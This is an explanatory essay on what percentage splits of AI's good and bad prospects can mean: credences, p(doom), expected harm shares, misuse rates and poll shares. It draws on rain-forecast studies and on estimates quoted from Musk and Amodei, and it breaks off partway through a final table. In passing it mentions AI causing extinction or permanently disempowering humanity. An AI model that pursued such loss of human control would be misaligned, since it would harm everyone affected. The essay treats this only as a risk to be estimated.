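# What a Percentage Split of AI Benefit and Harm Can Mean

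## What a percentage about AI can be a percentage of

Since about 2023, people have commonly summed up the prospects of artificial intelligence (AI) in a percentage. Heads of AI companies give these numbers in interviews, researchers give them in questionnaires, and polling firms put them in headlines. Some give the chance of a disaster. Others come in pairs, one for good and one for bad. For example, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has put a favourable course for AI at about 90% and a bad one at 10%, according to Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026). People who quote such numbers seldom say what they are percentages of.

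The sentence "AI is 90% good and 10% bad" has several readings, and facts that make one true can leave another false. A speaker may mean that there is a nine in ten chance that things turn out well. Another may mean a single future in which AI does both good and harm, with harm making up a tenth of the total. Someone who looks for abuse at an AI company could mean that one request in ten is malicious. The sentence might also be a garbled report of a poll in which 10% of people ticked "bad". The two numbers add up to 100 on every reading, so their sum doesn't show which one is meant.

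A percentage's reference class is the set of things it is a percentage of. The confident speaker's percentage is of possible futures, the abuse team's is of requests, and the pollster's is of people who answered a question. The reference class is harder to settle for a single future event. Hans Reichenbach pointed out in 1949, in a passage that *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) takes up, that such an event belongs to many classes at once and that each class yields its own probability. AI, for example, belongs to the class of new technologies, all of which humanity has survived so far. It may also become the first thing people have built that outdoes them at most mental work, and that class has no track record. The philosopher Alan Hájek concludes that a probability is always conditional on some way of describing the event, whereas *A Unifying Perspective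 on Probabilities as Model Predictions* disputes that there is a real problem here. Whichever view is right, someone reading a percentage in a newspaper needs to know its reference class.

### Credences and the rules they obey

When the class is possible futures, the percentage is a credence, which is how strongly a person believes something, expressed as a probability from 0 to 100%. Richard Pettigrew's *The Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of being 20% confident that you switched off the gas before you left. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes such "subjective" probabilities as statements about an assessor's beliefs given the available knowledge, and recommends comparing them with something familiar like a coin or a die. Someone with a 17% credence that AI ends in disaster is about as confident of that as they would be that a fair die will land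 on six. Only one future will happen, so the 17% cannot be the share of disasters observed in a sample of AI futures. An assessor who finds a single number too precise can give a range, such as 5 to 20%.

People with the same evidence can hold different credences about AI, and no rule of probability settles which of them is right. The rules govern only how one person's credences fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the basic ones. Every probability lies between 0 and 1 (0 and 100%), a logical certainty has probability 1, and if two things cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Credences that obey these rules are called coherent, a term that goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti.

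A partition is a list of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, so a person's credences in those outcomes have to add up to 100%. "Good" and "bad" form a partition only if there is nothing in between. A person who gives a 20% chance to AI turning out roughly neutral has only 80% left to divide between good and bad, so they cannot give good 90% and bad 10%.

The other consequence is that a part is never more probable than the whole. In Pettigrew's example, nobody should be more confident that sea level will rise by over two metres in the next hundred years than that it will rise by over one metre, since the higher rise includes the lower. The probability of the whole is the probability of the part plus the probability of the rest, which cannot be negative. Likewise, a person's credence in human extinction by 2100 should never exceed their credence in "extinction or some other permanent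 disaster" by 2100.

The traditional argument for obeying the rules of probability is that breaking them exposes a person to a sure loss. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) imagines someone with a credence of 0.5 that it will rain today and a credence of 0.6 that it will not. If credences fix the prices at which a person finds a bet fair, this person will pay 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it stays dry. The two tickets cost $1.10 together, but exactly one of them pays out, so the buyer loses 10 cents whatever the weather. If the two credences added up to less than 1, a bookmaker could guarantee the person a loss by buying the tickets from them instead of selling them. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a "Dutch book". A theorem shows that any betting odds that break the rules of probability allow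 a Dutch book, and a converse theorem shows that odds that obey the rules do not, given some restrictions on the bets allowed.

The threat of a sure loss is not very frightening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes through the obvious replies: a person can refuse to bet, may never meet a clever bookmaker, and might even profit, since the same faulty odds let a careless bookmaker hand over a sure gain. Breaking the rules also sometimes looks reasonable. The rules demand full confidence in every truth of logic, including truths that the person has no means of recognising, and 50% seems a more sensible answer from someone who has no idea. But Frank Ramsey, who first mentioned the argument, and de Finetti both took incoherence to be a kind of inconsistency, which is a more useful way to see it here. The person in the example has put two different prices on a guaranteed dollar. Nobody's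 opinion about AI is likely to bankrupt them, but it can still be inconsistent, and then they need to change at least one of their numbers.

Coherence is still a weak requirement, since a person can coherently give 99% to a good future and 1% to a bad one, or the reverse.

### The probability of catastrophe

The probability of catastrophe is how likely someone thinks it is that a stated disaster will happen by a stated date and under stated conditions. Online, people usually call it p(doom) and tend to leave out the date and conditions. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists some of the things the phrase can refer to: that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or that we die shortly after someone builds either artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across the board) or superintelligence (AI far beyond people).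 Because a 200-year period includes its first ten years, the probability that AI kills us within ten years can be no higher than the probability that it does so within 200, and it could be much lower.

The disaster also needs a definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three endpoints: extinction, where every human is dead; irreversible collapse, where people may survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation; and permanent disempowerment, where humanity loses all meaningful influence over its long-term future and cannot get it back, possibly while living in comfort. These can overlap but are not equivalent, and people disagree about which of them count as "doom". In an informal poll of 21 people on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, about 80% did not count disempowerment (*quick polls on agi doom*). The respondents were a tiny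 group of volunteers, but their answers show that two readers of the same forum can each give a p(doom) and mean different events.

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". This careful wording specifies an event and a cause but no deadline, so a respondent who thinks of the next thirty years and one who thinks of the next thousand can both answer honestly. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reuses the question word for word and puts it to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It also requests a lower and an upper bound, with 90% confidence that the probability lies between them. That 90% measures confidence in a range of probabilities, but a reader who saw it alone could easily take it for a forecast.

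Conditions make the largest difference of all. A conditional probability is the probability of something on the assumption that something else is true. If *C* is a catastrophe caused by AI and *S* is the event that someone builds superintelligence, then

$$P(C)=P(C\mid S)\,P(S)+P(C\mid \text{not }S)\,P(\text{not }S)$$

where the upright bar reads "given". Suppose a person gives a 50% chance to anyone building superintelligence this century, a 20% chance to catastrophe this century if someone does, and no chance otherwise. The formula yields 0.20 × 0.50 + 0 × 0.50, or 10%. This person could truthfully answer "20%" to one interviewer and "10%" to the next. One of the comments under *Stop talking about p(doom)* raises a further condition, which is what people do about the danger: the probability given effective worldwide regulation may be a lot lower than the probability if nobody acts.

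### From chances to amounts

A credence in catastrophe doesn't measure how bad the catastrophe would be or how good the other outcomes would be. The expected value accounts for both by averaging over possible futures, multiplying the amount of benefit or harm in each future by that future's probability and adding the results. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, give an example with a 30% probability of a harm of 1,000 and a 70% probability of no harm. The expected harm is 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 0 = 300, an amount that occurs in neither outcome.

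An expected value is a kind of mean, or average. The median is the middle value, with at least half of the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it. In the case just given, the median harm is 0 and the mean is 300. Survey answers also have a median and a mean. If five people put the probability of catastrophe at 1, 1, 5, 10 and 83%, their median answer is 5% and their mean answer is 20%, and a headline could report either.

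In ordinary talk, "risk" can mean either the chance of harm or the amount of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes five common technical meanings, including the probability of an unwanted event and its statistical expectation, which is the probability multiplied by some measure of severity. The expectation sense came into risk analysis with a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, and some analysts now regard it as the only correct one. If an accident has a 1% chance of happening and would kill a thousand people, one person can report the risk as 1% and another as ten deaths without disagreeing.

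With this in hand the remaining readings are easy to state. List the possible futures so that they form a partition, and write $p_i$ for the probability of future number *i*, $b_i$ for the total benefit that AI brings in that future and $h_i$ for the total harm. The probability of catastrophe is the sum of $p_i$ over the futures that contain the catastrophe. The chance of net harm is the credence that AI's total harm will exceed its total benefit:

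$$\text{chance of net harm}=\sum_{i:\;h_i>b_i}p_i$$

The expected harm share is expected harm divided by expected harm plus expected benefit, with both measured on one scale:

$$\text{expected harm share}=\frac{\sum_i p_i h_i}{\sum_i p_i h_i+\sum_i p_i b_i}$$

The misuse rate involves no futures at all. It is a count of things people have already done with AI:

$$\text{misuse rate}=\frac{\text{uses counted as misuse}}{\text{all uses counted}}$$

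It is also not a rate of harm, because much misuse fails and an honest request can end in damage. A low rate of harm per use also doesn't imply a low chance of harm overall. Gasiola and colleagues compare the event "this interaction with an AI system causes harm" with the event "some interaction causes harm during the year". The second is much more probable because the risk accumulates over users and over time. If each interaction independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful interaction is about 63% after a million interactions and above 99.9% after ten million. Both ways of counting are legitimate, so a company can choose the one that makes its product look safer. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for picking the convenient interpretation of a risk.

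The last kind of percentage is the respondent share, the percentage of people surveyed who gave a certain answer. It describes the respondents, not AI. The 80% in the forum poll above, for example, measures how 21 people use the word "doom". A respondent share can be useful evidence about AI when the respondents know something about the subject, but inferring a probability of harm from "40% of people expect harm" requires a further argument about how well those people judge such things.

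### One technology with three futures

An invented example shows how much these numbers can differ. Suppose AI can turn out in only three ways, and benefit and harm are measured in the same arbitrary unit.

| Future | Probability | Benefit | Harm | Misuse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 85% | 100 | 10 | 0.2% |
| Mixed | 10% | 50 | 60 | 0.2% |
| Catastrophic | 5% | 10 | 2,000 | 0.2% |

The three probabilities add up to 100%, as they must. The probability of catastrophe can be read straight off the bottom row: 5%.

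Harm exceeds benefit in the mixed future (60 against 50) and in the catastrophic one (2,000 against 10), so the chance of net harm is 10% + 5% = 15%. This chance must be at least 5%, because the catastrophic future is one of the futures with net harm. Given only that AI had done net harm, the probability of catastrophe would be 5 out of 15, or one third.

For the expected harm share, the expected benefit is

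$$0.85\times100+0.10\times50+0.05\times10=85+5+0.5=90.5$$

and the expected harm is

$$0.85\times10+0.10\times60+0.05\times2{,}000=8.5+6+100=114.5$$

Harm's share is 114.5 divided by 205, or about 56%. Of the 114.5 units of expected harm, 100 come from a future with only a 5% chance of happening.

The misuse rate is 0.2%, or two million uses in every billion.

People who agree on every figure in the table can truthfully describe this technology as 95% good and 5% bad, 85% good and 15% bad, 44% good and 56% bad, or 99.8% good and 0.2% bad. The median future is a great one, with a benefit of 100 and a harm of 10, but expected benefit minus expected harm is 90.5 − 114.5 = −24. That negative result matters to someone deciding whether to build the technology, and it can't be inferred from either the 5% or the 15%.

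Of the four, the misuse rate is the least informative about which future is coming. The example gives it the same value in every row, so even a perfect measurement of it would not help distinguish one future from another. In reality, a world heading for catastrophe might well have more misuse early on, but the count alone cannot establish whether it would.

A poll would add another percentage, the share of respondents who give a particular answer. Suppose a thousand people all accept the figures in the table, and a pollster asks them to answer yes or no to whether AI will do more harm than good. Each of them gives that a 15% chance, so they all answer no, and the share saying "more harm than good" is 0%. If the pollster instead asks whether the expected harm is larger than the expected benefit, they all answer yes and the share is 100%, even though their beliefs are the same.

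The expected harm share is easy to confuse with the average of the harm shares in each future. Harm as a share of harm plus benefit is about 9%, 55% and 99.5% in the three futures, and the average of these shares, weighted by the probability of each future, is about 18%. The catastrophic future raises this average much less than it raises the expected harm share, because a share can't exceed 100% however large the harm is. Someone who gives a number for "the typical mix of good and bad" may well have something like the 18% in mind, rather than the 56% that comes from adding up all the good and all the bad across futures.

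### What needs a common unit

The 56% expected harm share depends on measuring harm and benefit on the same scale. The table assumes that a catastrophe counts as a harm of 2,000 and a great future as a benefit of 100. If the catastrophe counted as 200 instead, the share would fall to about 21%, and at 20,000 it would rise to about 92%. The probability of catastrophe would still be 5% in each case, because it requires a definition of catastrophe but no judgment about how much benefit would make up for one.

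The chance of net harm falls between the two. It stays at 15% under both of those changes because the size of the difference between harm and benefit in each future doesn't matter, only which is larger. But it still depends on the unit. If someone thinks the table overrates all harms and halves them, the mixed future has a harm of 30 against a benefit of 50 and becomes a good one. The chance of net harm then drops from 15% to 5%, and the expected harm share drops from 56% to about 39%.

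Finding a real unit is hard. The usual candidate is money, and Gasiola and colleagues examine how well it works under the European Union's AI Act, which defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm. Money works tolerably for damage to property or a business, but poorly for harm to free expression or democracy. When the European Commission assessed the law's impact, it stated that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least in monetary value. Courts do sometimes assign a monetary value to such harms. An EU court, for example, ordered the Commission to pay 400 euros in damages for unlawfully transferring one person's data to a country outside the EU. Gasiola and colleagues suggest that harms that can't be valued in money can still be ranked by severity, using coarse grades such as low, medium, high and very high.

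Ranking is enough for many legal purposes, and if it also covered benefits, it would be enough to work out the chance of net harm. It cannot produce an expected harm share, because "very high" cannot be multiplied by 5%. A different problem arises for people who hold that human extinction would be infinitely bad, so that no finite benefit could offset it. For them, AI's expected harm share is 100% whether the probability of extinction is one in ten or one in a billion.

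## How people understand a 30% chance of rain

A missing reference class would matter less if readers reliably filled in the right one. Weather forecasts are a good test of whether they do, because few other percentages about the future reach so many people so often. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means.

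The researchers approached people in public places in the autumn of 2002 and paid them to take part. Each person chose the most and least appropriate of three meanings: that it will rain tomorrow in 30% of the region, that it will rain tomorrow for 30% of the time, or that it will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow. The researchers counted the last, the "days" meaning, as correct. They picked cities whose residents had been seeing rain probabilities for very different lengths of time.

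| City | People asked | Rain probabilities in the mass media | Most popular meaning | Share choosing "days" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | Since 1965 | Days | About two-thirds |
| Amsterdam | 117 | Since 1975 | Time | One-fifth to one-third |
| Berlin | 219 | Since the late 1980s | Time | One-fifth to one-third |
| Milan | 203 | On the internet only | Time | One-fifth to one-third |
| Athens | 108 | None | Time | One-fifth to one-third |

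About a quarter of the New Yorkers chose the time meaning, and a few chose the region meaning. In Athens, first choices split fairly evenly among the three meanings. In all four European cities, people most often rejected the days meaning as the worst. One person in Milan said, "A percentage of days is most absurd."

Experience with these forecasts didn't help much. People in Amsterdam, where the forecasts had been in use for 27 years, did no better than people in the other European cities. People who had lived with rain probabilities for more of their lives were somewhat more likely to choose the days interpretation, but the correlation was only 0.2.

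When people explained the forecast in their own words, most repeated it ("a 3 in 10 chance"). Several in New York and Berlin instead thought that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Berlin said that 30 of every 100 clouds in the sky would be black. Many felt they knew what the number meant but found they couldn't explain it.

### What the forecaster means

The US National Weather Service defines a chance of rain as the likelihood of a measurable amount of precipitation at any given point in the forecast area during a stated period. According to *Not as gloomy as we thought* (Juanchich and Sirota, 2019), forecasters get this number mainly by running many computer simulations of tomorrow's weather, each with slightly different settings, and calculating the proportion in which it rains. Some then adjust the result based on experience. Agencies' methods differ in detail,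 and meteorologists have not agreed on a single one.

The American service also accounts for how much of the area the rain would cover. If a forecaster is 60% confident that rain will arrive and expects it to fall on half the area, the chance at any given point is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. The region meaning is therefore right if rain is certain to fall on exactly 30% of the area and is equally likely to fall on any part of it, since each point then has a 30% chance. But people can't know from the forecast alone whether this is the case.

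Checking a forecast of a 30% chance of rain requires data from many days, because a single day, wet or dry, can't refute it. One way to check is to collect all the days that had a 30% forecast, perhaps 200 of them, and count how many were wet. If the number is close to 60, the forecaster's 30% is well calibrated, meaning that events given that probability happen about that often.

A second definition of the number applies to a single day. Murphy and Winkler proposed in 1971 that a forecaster who says 30% is indifferent between three dollars for certain and ten dollars if it rains. They said explicitly that this applies to a unique situation, not to a large collection of similar ones. The 30% is then a credence, and belief is linked to betting prices as in a Dutch book. Gigerenzer and colleagues reply that meteorologists still score the forecaster over a class of days, so the public needs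 to hear what that class is. The two definitions are compatible, because the 30% can express a belief about tomorrow while the forecaster's record over many days is a reason to trust it.

### The psychiatrist and the side effect

Gigerenzer describes a psychiatrist who, when prescribing the antidepressant Prozac, used to warn patients that they had a 30 to 50% chance of developing a sexual problem. Many became anxious. The psychiatrist then switched to saying that three to five out of every ten patients have such a problem, which seemed to put people more at ease. The psychiatrist only then thought to ask how patients had understood the original warning. Many had thought that something would go wrong in 30 to 50% of their own sexual encounters.

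If the figure is 40%, the psychiatrist means that about 40 of 100 patients will have the problem, while the patients think all 100 will have it in about 40% of their sexual encounters. If the 40 affected patients had trouble every time, and everyone had sex equally often, 40% of all encounters would go wrong under either reading, but each patient's prospects would be very different.

People make the same mistake when they read a probability about the future of AI as a share of its uses or effects. If an expert gives a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe, a reader might conclude that about a tenth of what AI does is harmful. That reader has treated a share of possible futures as a share of the events in one future, just as the patients treated a share of patients as a share of one patient's encounters, and the Europeans who chose "time" treated a share of days as a share of the hours in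 one day. In each case, people mistake uncertainty about *whether* something will happen for certainty that it will happen to a limited extent.

The effect of the slip depends on the subject. It alarmed the psychiatrist's patients, since each of them expected to be affected. With rain, it seems to make people a little more cautious. People who chose the region meaning would take an umbrella at a 51% chance of rain on average, compared with 56% for those who chose days. With AI, it probably makes people less worried. A world in which a tenth of AI's effects are harmful sounds like the present one, with its scams and mistakes, and the other nine-tenths make up for them. If there is instead a 10% chance of catastrophe, the benefits may not make up for the harm, because extinction would leave nobody to enjoy them.

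People can misread a 30% chance of rain as meaning that three out of ten meteorologists expect rain, and they can misread a percentage about AI the same way. Someone who hears "a 10% chance" as "10% of experts expect it" has mistaken a degree of belief for a share of survey respondents.

### Whether the question was unfair

The results of the rain study depend a good deal on how researchers word the options. In 1980 Murphy and colleagues asked 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, mostly students, a similar question, and only 3% chose the time meaning and 3% the area meaning. Most of the confusion was about the event. 56% thought the forecast meant rain *somewhere* in the area, and 39% correctly chose rain at a particular point. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that their own results may differ because of the sample, or because of the longer and more careful wording of the two popular options.

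*Not as gloomy as we thought* makes the strongest criticism, that the phrase "30% of the days like tomorrow" is hard to understand. When 92 Americans rated five possible meanings of the forecast, they found this one the least comprehensible and imaginable, the least useful and the least correct. Juanchich and Sirota therefore wrote a new correct option, in which it rains according to "30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts", and gave it to 114 Americans alongside the time and region meanings. Of those who chose one of the three, 67% chose correctly, compared with 53% in an earlier study that used the days wording with people from the same online pool.

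Part of that improvement may not be real. In a pilot study with 121 people, 29% thought the new phrase referred to a number of forecasters, such as three out of ten, which is a classic misreading. The main study didn't offer that reading as an option, so people who held it could have picked the correct answer and been counted as right. The results of a second question are more reassuring. Asked what was absolutely true given the forecast, 73% said it might not rain at all, while about a quarter thought rain was certain and only the place or time was in doubt. Most of these people understood that the percentage expressed uncertainty about whether it would rain, even if they couldn't have said what it was a percentage of.

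Clearer wording hasn't always led most people to the correct answer, though. In *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change*, Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig (2020) report asking a representative sample of 1,004 people in Germany in 2017. The correct option referred to the days for which forecasters issue this forecast, which is clearer than "days like tomorrow". Only 23% chose it, and 47% chose the area meaning. Among 144 meteorological experts at the German weather service, 77% chose days and a surprising 21% chose area, though the lack of an agreed definition may explain some of the area answers.

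Open questions avoid the problem of clumsy answer options, but people can respond by restating the forecast, which doesn't reveal whether they understood it. In *How Forecasts Expressing Uncertainty are Perceived by UK Students*, Peachey, Schultz and colleagues (2013) asked 92 students in Manchester to explain a 60% chance of rain as specifically as they could. Two-thirds restated it, and 4% gave an answer along the lines of "If tomorrow happens 10 times, 6 of them would be rainy".

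Based on these studies, the share of people who misunderstand a rain forecast could be anywhere from about a quarter to about three-quarters.

### Naming the class and counting cases

Gigerenzer and colleagues suggested a simple remedy: add a sentence or two to the forecast to explain that in three out of ten cases when meteorologists make this prediction, there is at least a trace of rain the next day. The addition would also make clear that the percentage doesn't refer to how long, where or how much it will rain.

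Tests of such remedies have had mixed results. Juanchich and Sirota (2016), in *How to improve people's interpretation of probabilities of precipitation*, ran two studies with 1,337 people in Britain and the United States. Stating the reference class helped only when the forecast also made clear which area it covered. Replacing the percentage with words made no difference, so the percentage format probably doesn't cause the misunderstanding.

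Stating the chance of no rain also seems to help people understand a forecast. The psychologist Susan Joslyn and her colleagues tested more than 450 students in the rainy Pacific Northwest, according to *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009). In the first experiment, only 43% recognised that the forecast did not indicate how long it would rain or over how much of the region. In a later experiment, students made fewer errors when the forecast gave both the chance of rain and the chance of no rain.

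Another popular remedy is to use natural frequencies, which are counts of cases, such as "3 in 10 days". Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*, reviewed 327 studies on communicating probabilities and found no consistent advantage of frequencies over percentages. One study in the review, by Neace and colleagues, did find fewer errors with frequencies, but the benefit largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for the reference class. That makes sense. "Three in ten days with this forecast" names a class, while "a 3 in 10 chance of rain tomorrow" is the old percentage in different digits. (Asking people to *answer* in a different format can change the number they give, which is a separate problem.)

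Forecasters still have reason to give probabilities. In nearly all the studies on this question that Ripberger and colleagues reviewed, people made better decisions, trusted the forecast more or understood it better when it included a probability than when it only stated what the weather would be.

### Ten out of a hundred possible futures

Experts can easily name the reference class when they talk about AI, too. An expert can say "I think there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. That is how likely I think it is, not how much of AI's use is harmful." The expert can also give the chance of the alternative, but the wording matters. "90% good and 10% bad" gives both numbers and is still ambiguous. "A 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of no extinction" is much harder to read as a mixture, and it doesn't imply that every future without extinction is a good one.

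Frequencies suit a misuse rate, because AI companies can count requests, but they are more awkward for AI's overall effect on the world, which will have only one outcome. A writer can instead describe a 10% chance of extinction from AI as extinction in 10 out of 100 possible futures.

This helps prevent the mistake that the psychiatrist's patients made. It places extinction in ten of the futures and not in the other ninety, so it is hard to read as saying that a tenth of AI's effects are bad. Some people also think this way without prompting. A young woman in Athens told Gigerenzer's team, "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow." Of these experiments, the one that used the ensemble wording in *Not as gloomy as we thought* came closest to testing possible futures. That wording did better than "days like tomorrow", although some people took it to mean forecasters. But the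 experiment was about rain, so it doesn't establish that the wording would work for AI.

A weather forecaster can count how many simulations in an ensemble produce rain, but nobody has simulated the next century this way. The expert began with a credence of 10% and multiplied it by 100, so "10 out of 100 possible futures" contains no more evidence than "10%" did, although it sounds like the result of a count.

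The number of possible futures also depends on how they are divided. In the invented example of a technology with great, mixed and catastrophic futures, one of the three was catastrophic, but its probability was 5%, not 33%. Splitting the great future into ten varieties would make the catastrophic future one of twelve without changing its probability. The share of futures that are catastrophic matches the probability of catastrophe only if all the futures are equally likely, and to divide them that way, someone has to decide on the probabilities first.

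Comparing the credence to a die roll or a lottery is less misleading, because it conveys the speaker's confidence without implying that anyone has examined possible futures.

A forecast about AI can belong to one real class of repeated cases, the forecasts made by the same person. Gigerenzer suggests wording rain forecasts in terms of the occasions on which meteorologists make a given prediction. One could similarly collect all the events to which a forecaster has given a 10% chance and check whether about one in ten happened. A good record would be some reason to take the forecaster's number seriously. But the record would cover only questions that have already been settled, and someone who is well calibrated about next year's AI products may not be well calibrated about human extinction.

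## Two-way splits by Elon Musk and Dario Amodei

On 23 September 2026 Musk gave an interview to China Central Television (CCTV), the Chinese state broadcaster. The interviewer cited his prediction of a billion humanoid robots within ten years and asked what ordinary life would be like by then. In the Chinese transcript, *央视财经专访埃隆·马斯克，完整视频来了！* (陈, 2026), Musk replies that he will concentrate on the optimistic outlook, which has a probability of 90%. He adds that people can't ignore "that 10% risk of being replaced" (那10%被替代的风险), so they must take AI safety very seriously.

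He then describes the 90% but not the 10%. In his scenario, everyone has a friendly robot like C-3PO or R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, which can look after elderly parents and mind and tutor the children. Robots work all 168 hours of the week, and one person can direct hundreds or thousands of them. Incomes are high all over the world, and money starts to lose its meaning. Anyone who wants a castle can have robots build one.

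Musk presumably spoke English, so the Chinese phrase is a translation, and his own words may have been milder or stronger. The phrase is also unclear about whether robots replace workers or AI replaces humanity. The rest of the interview suggests the second meaning. In Musk's optimistic future, robots do everything people want done and then find more work for themselves, so they replace workers there too, and job loss can't separate the 10% from the 90%. He also treats the 10% as a reason for AI safety, not for retraining or unemployment pay. His original English might still show that this interpretation is wrong.

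News reports changed the statement further. 央视网's *央视财经专访马斯克，这些热点问题回应了！* (2026), a summary published on CCTV's website the same day, kept the helpful robots but left out both percentages. Three days later Life.ru reported both, but as 90% for a favourable scenario and 10% for a "negative scenario", a phrase it also put under its headline. A negative scenario could be any bad outcome, not only being replaced but also, for example, a war fought with AI or a dictatorship that runs on it. Someone who gives replacement a 10% chance must therefore give negative scenarios as a whole at least 10%, and could coherently give them 30%.

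### The earlier 10 to 20%

Musk had been estimating the chance of a bad outcome for some time. At an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2024, he said AI was "most likely going to be great", with a chance "that could be 10% to 20%, that it goes bad" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024).

In September 2026, Senator Ted Cruz applied the same range to a much more specific event, saying on television that Musk had told him AI had a 10 to 20% chance of wiping out humanity. According to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026), Cruz was referring to a conversation on his own podcast, in which Musk had said it might happen in the next "5 to 10 years". One of the two headlines on TMZ's report gave the chance as 20%.

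When Musk spoke to *The Economist* in July 2026, the interviewer asked whether the chance of killer robots ending humanity was still between 10 and 20%. 赵 reports in *马斯克最新访谈* that Musk did not dispute the range, said he would board a rocket with those odds of exploding, and called great benefits for everyone the most likely result. Fong's *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI* attributes to Musk the view that robots and autonomous systems have a 10 to 20% chance of "annihilating humanity". That fairly describes what Musk had told Cruz, but in the *Economist* interview the number came from the interviewer.

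Musk's 90% from September 2026 fits only the bottom of this range. The optimistic future requires humanity to survive, so the two probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, and a 90% chance of that future leaves at most 10% for annihilation. Different deadlines don't explain the mismatch, because Musk gave Cruz a period of five to ten years and the CCTV interviewer asked about life in ten years. Musk may have become more optimistic, or he may have been using round numbers.

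A later remark doesn't help to decide between these. On 1 December 2026 he told *Tablet* magazine, without giving a figure, that the chance of a superintelligence killing all or nearly all humans was "not zero", according to 观察者网's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026). This doesn't show that his estimate had fallen, since in Riyadh he said the chances "aren't zero" immediately after putting them at 10 to 20%.

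### Amodei's 25%

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. At an event in Washington in September 2025, an interviewer asked for his p(doom). "I really hate that term," Amodei replied, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*. He then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a "75% chance that things go really, really well."

Axios explains p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, and notes that Amodei had given 25% before. But his phrase on this occasion, "really, really badly", covers more than extinction. It would also describe a world in which AI allowed one government to rule permanently by terror, even with billions of people still alive. The probability he gives to extinction can therefore be no higher than 25%, and may be much lower.

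### A chance of good, or an amount of it

Musk and Amodei were both talking about the future, so their percentages cannot be a misuse rate or a respondent share. They could be either the chances of benefit and harm or the amounts of each. If they are amounts, the smaller number is an expected harm share.

The two readings can give the same number, but only in a special case. Suppose there are two possible futures, a bad one with probability *p* that contains only harm, of amount *H*, and a good one that contains only benefit, of amount *B*. Then

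$$\text{expected harm share}=\frac{pH}{pH+(1-p)B}$$

For any *p* between 0 and 1, this equals *p* only if *H* = *B*, meaning the bad future is exactly as bad as the good one is good. If the bad future is ten times as bad, a 10% chance of it gives an expected harm share of 1 ÷ 1.9, or about 53%, and a 25% chance gives about 77%.

Nothing in Musk's interview suggests that he was weighing amounts of benefit and harm. The transcript has the word for probability (概率) next to the 90%, and he describes that 90% as one complete future, not as the better part of a mixed one. Amodei's "chance that things go" refers just as clearly to probability. Someone could use 10% for both the probability and the amount of harm if they thought the end of humanity was only as bad as a world of robot servants is good, but few people would say that.

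### What falls between two boxes

Musk and Amodei each gave probabilities for two outcomes. Each pair adds up to 100%, but the two outcomes as worded don't cover every possibility.

AI might turn out about as useful as the internet, with comparable nuisances. That outcome would be neither really, really good nor really, really bad, so its probability is zero if Amodei's numbers are taken literally. It would also fit neither of Musk's outcomes, because people could not get castles on request and nobody would have been replaced.

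In the *Tablet* interview, Musk mentioned a future that fits neither side of his split, a global thermonuclear war that would set civilisation back for a while, and listed it separately from a runaway superintelligence. According to 赵, he also set such a war aside before predicting an age of abundance by about 2036 in the *Economist* interview. Musk may likewise have assumed that no such war would happen when he gave the 90–10 split. If so, and if he gave such a war a 5% chance, his overall credences would be 0.95 × 90% = 85.5% for the optimistic future, 0.95 × 10% = 9.5% for replacement, and 5% for the war.

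Futures that bring both great wealth and great loss are harder to classify as good or bad. Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, according to Axios. If that happens in the same decade as cures for most cancers, two people could agree on what happened and still disagree about whether the decade was a triumph or a disaster.

In Musk's case the overlap may be very large. *The Economist*'s interviewer asked him whether people would still be in control in ten years. He thought it unlikely, and compared humans beside a far more intelligent AI to chimpanzees. "Unlikely" puts the chance that people lose control above 50%. Two events with probabilities of 90% and 50% must overlap, because together they exceed 100%:

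$$P(\text{optimistic and no control})\ge 0.9+0.5-1=0.4$$

On these figures, Musk gives at least a 40% chance to a future that is both prosperous and outside human control. He counts that future as good, but if people could never regain their influence, it would meet Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of permanent disempowerment, which they list beside extinction as a way for AI to eliminate humanity. The 40% is rough because it combines remarks from two interviews and takes a casual "unlikely" literally. Still, the figures suggest that by "being replaced" Musk means something worse than losing control. Otherwise he would have given the same outcome more than 50% in one interview and 10% in the other.

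### Why subtraction fails

A listener who hears only the bad number may be tempted to work out the good one by subtraction. If there is a 10% chance of extinction, the reasoning goes, there must be a 90% chance that AI turns out well. These three invented people all give extinction a 10% chance:

| Person | Extinction | Bad, but humanity survives | Neither good nor bad | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
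| A | 10% | 15% | 15% | 60% |
| B | 10% | 5% | 10% | 75% |
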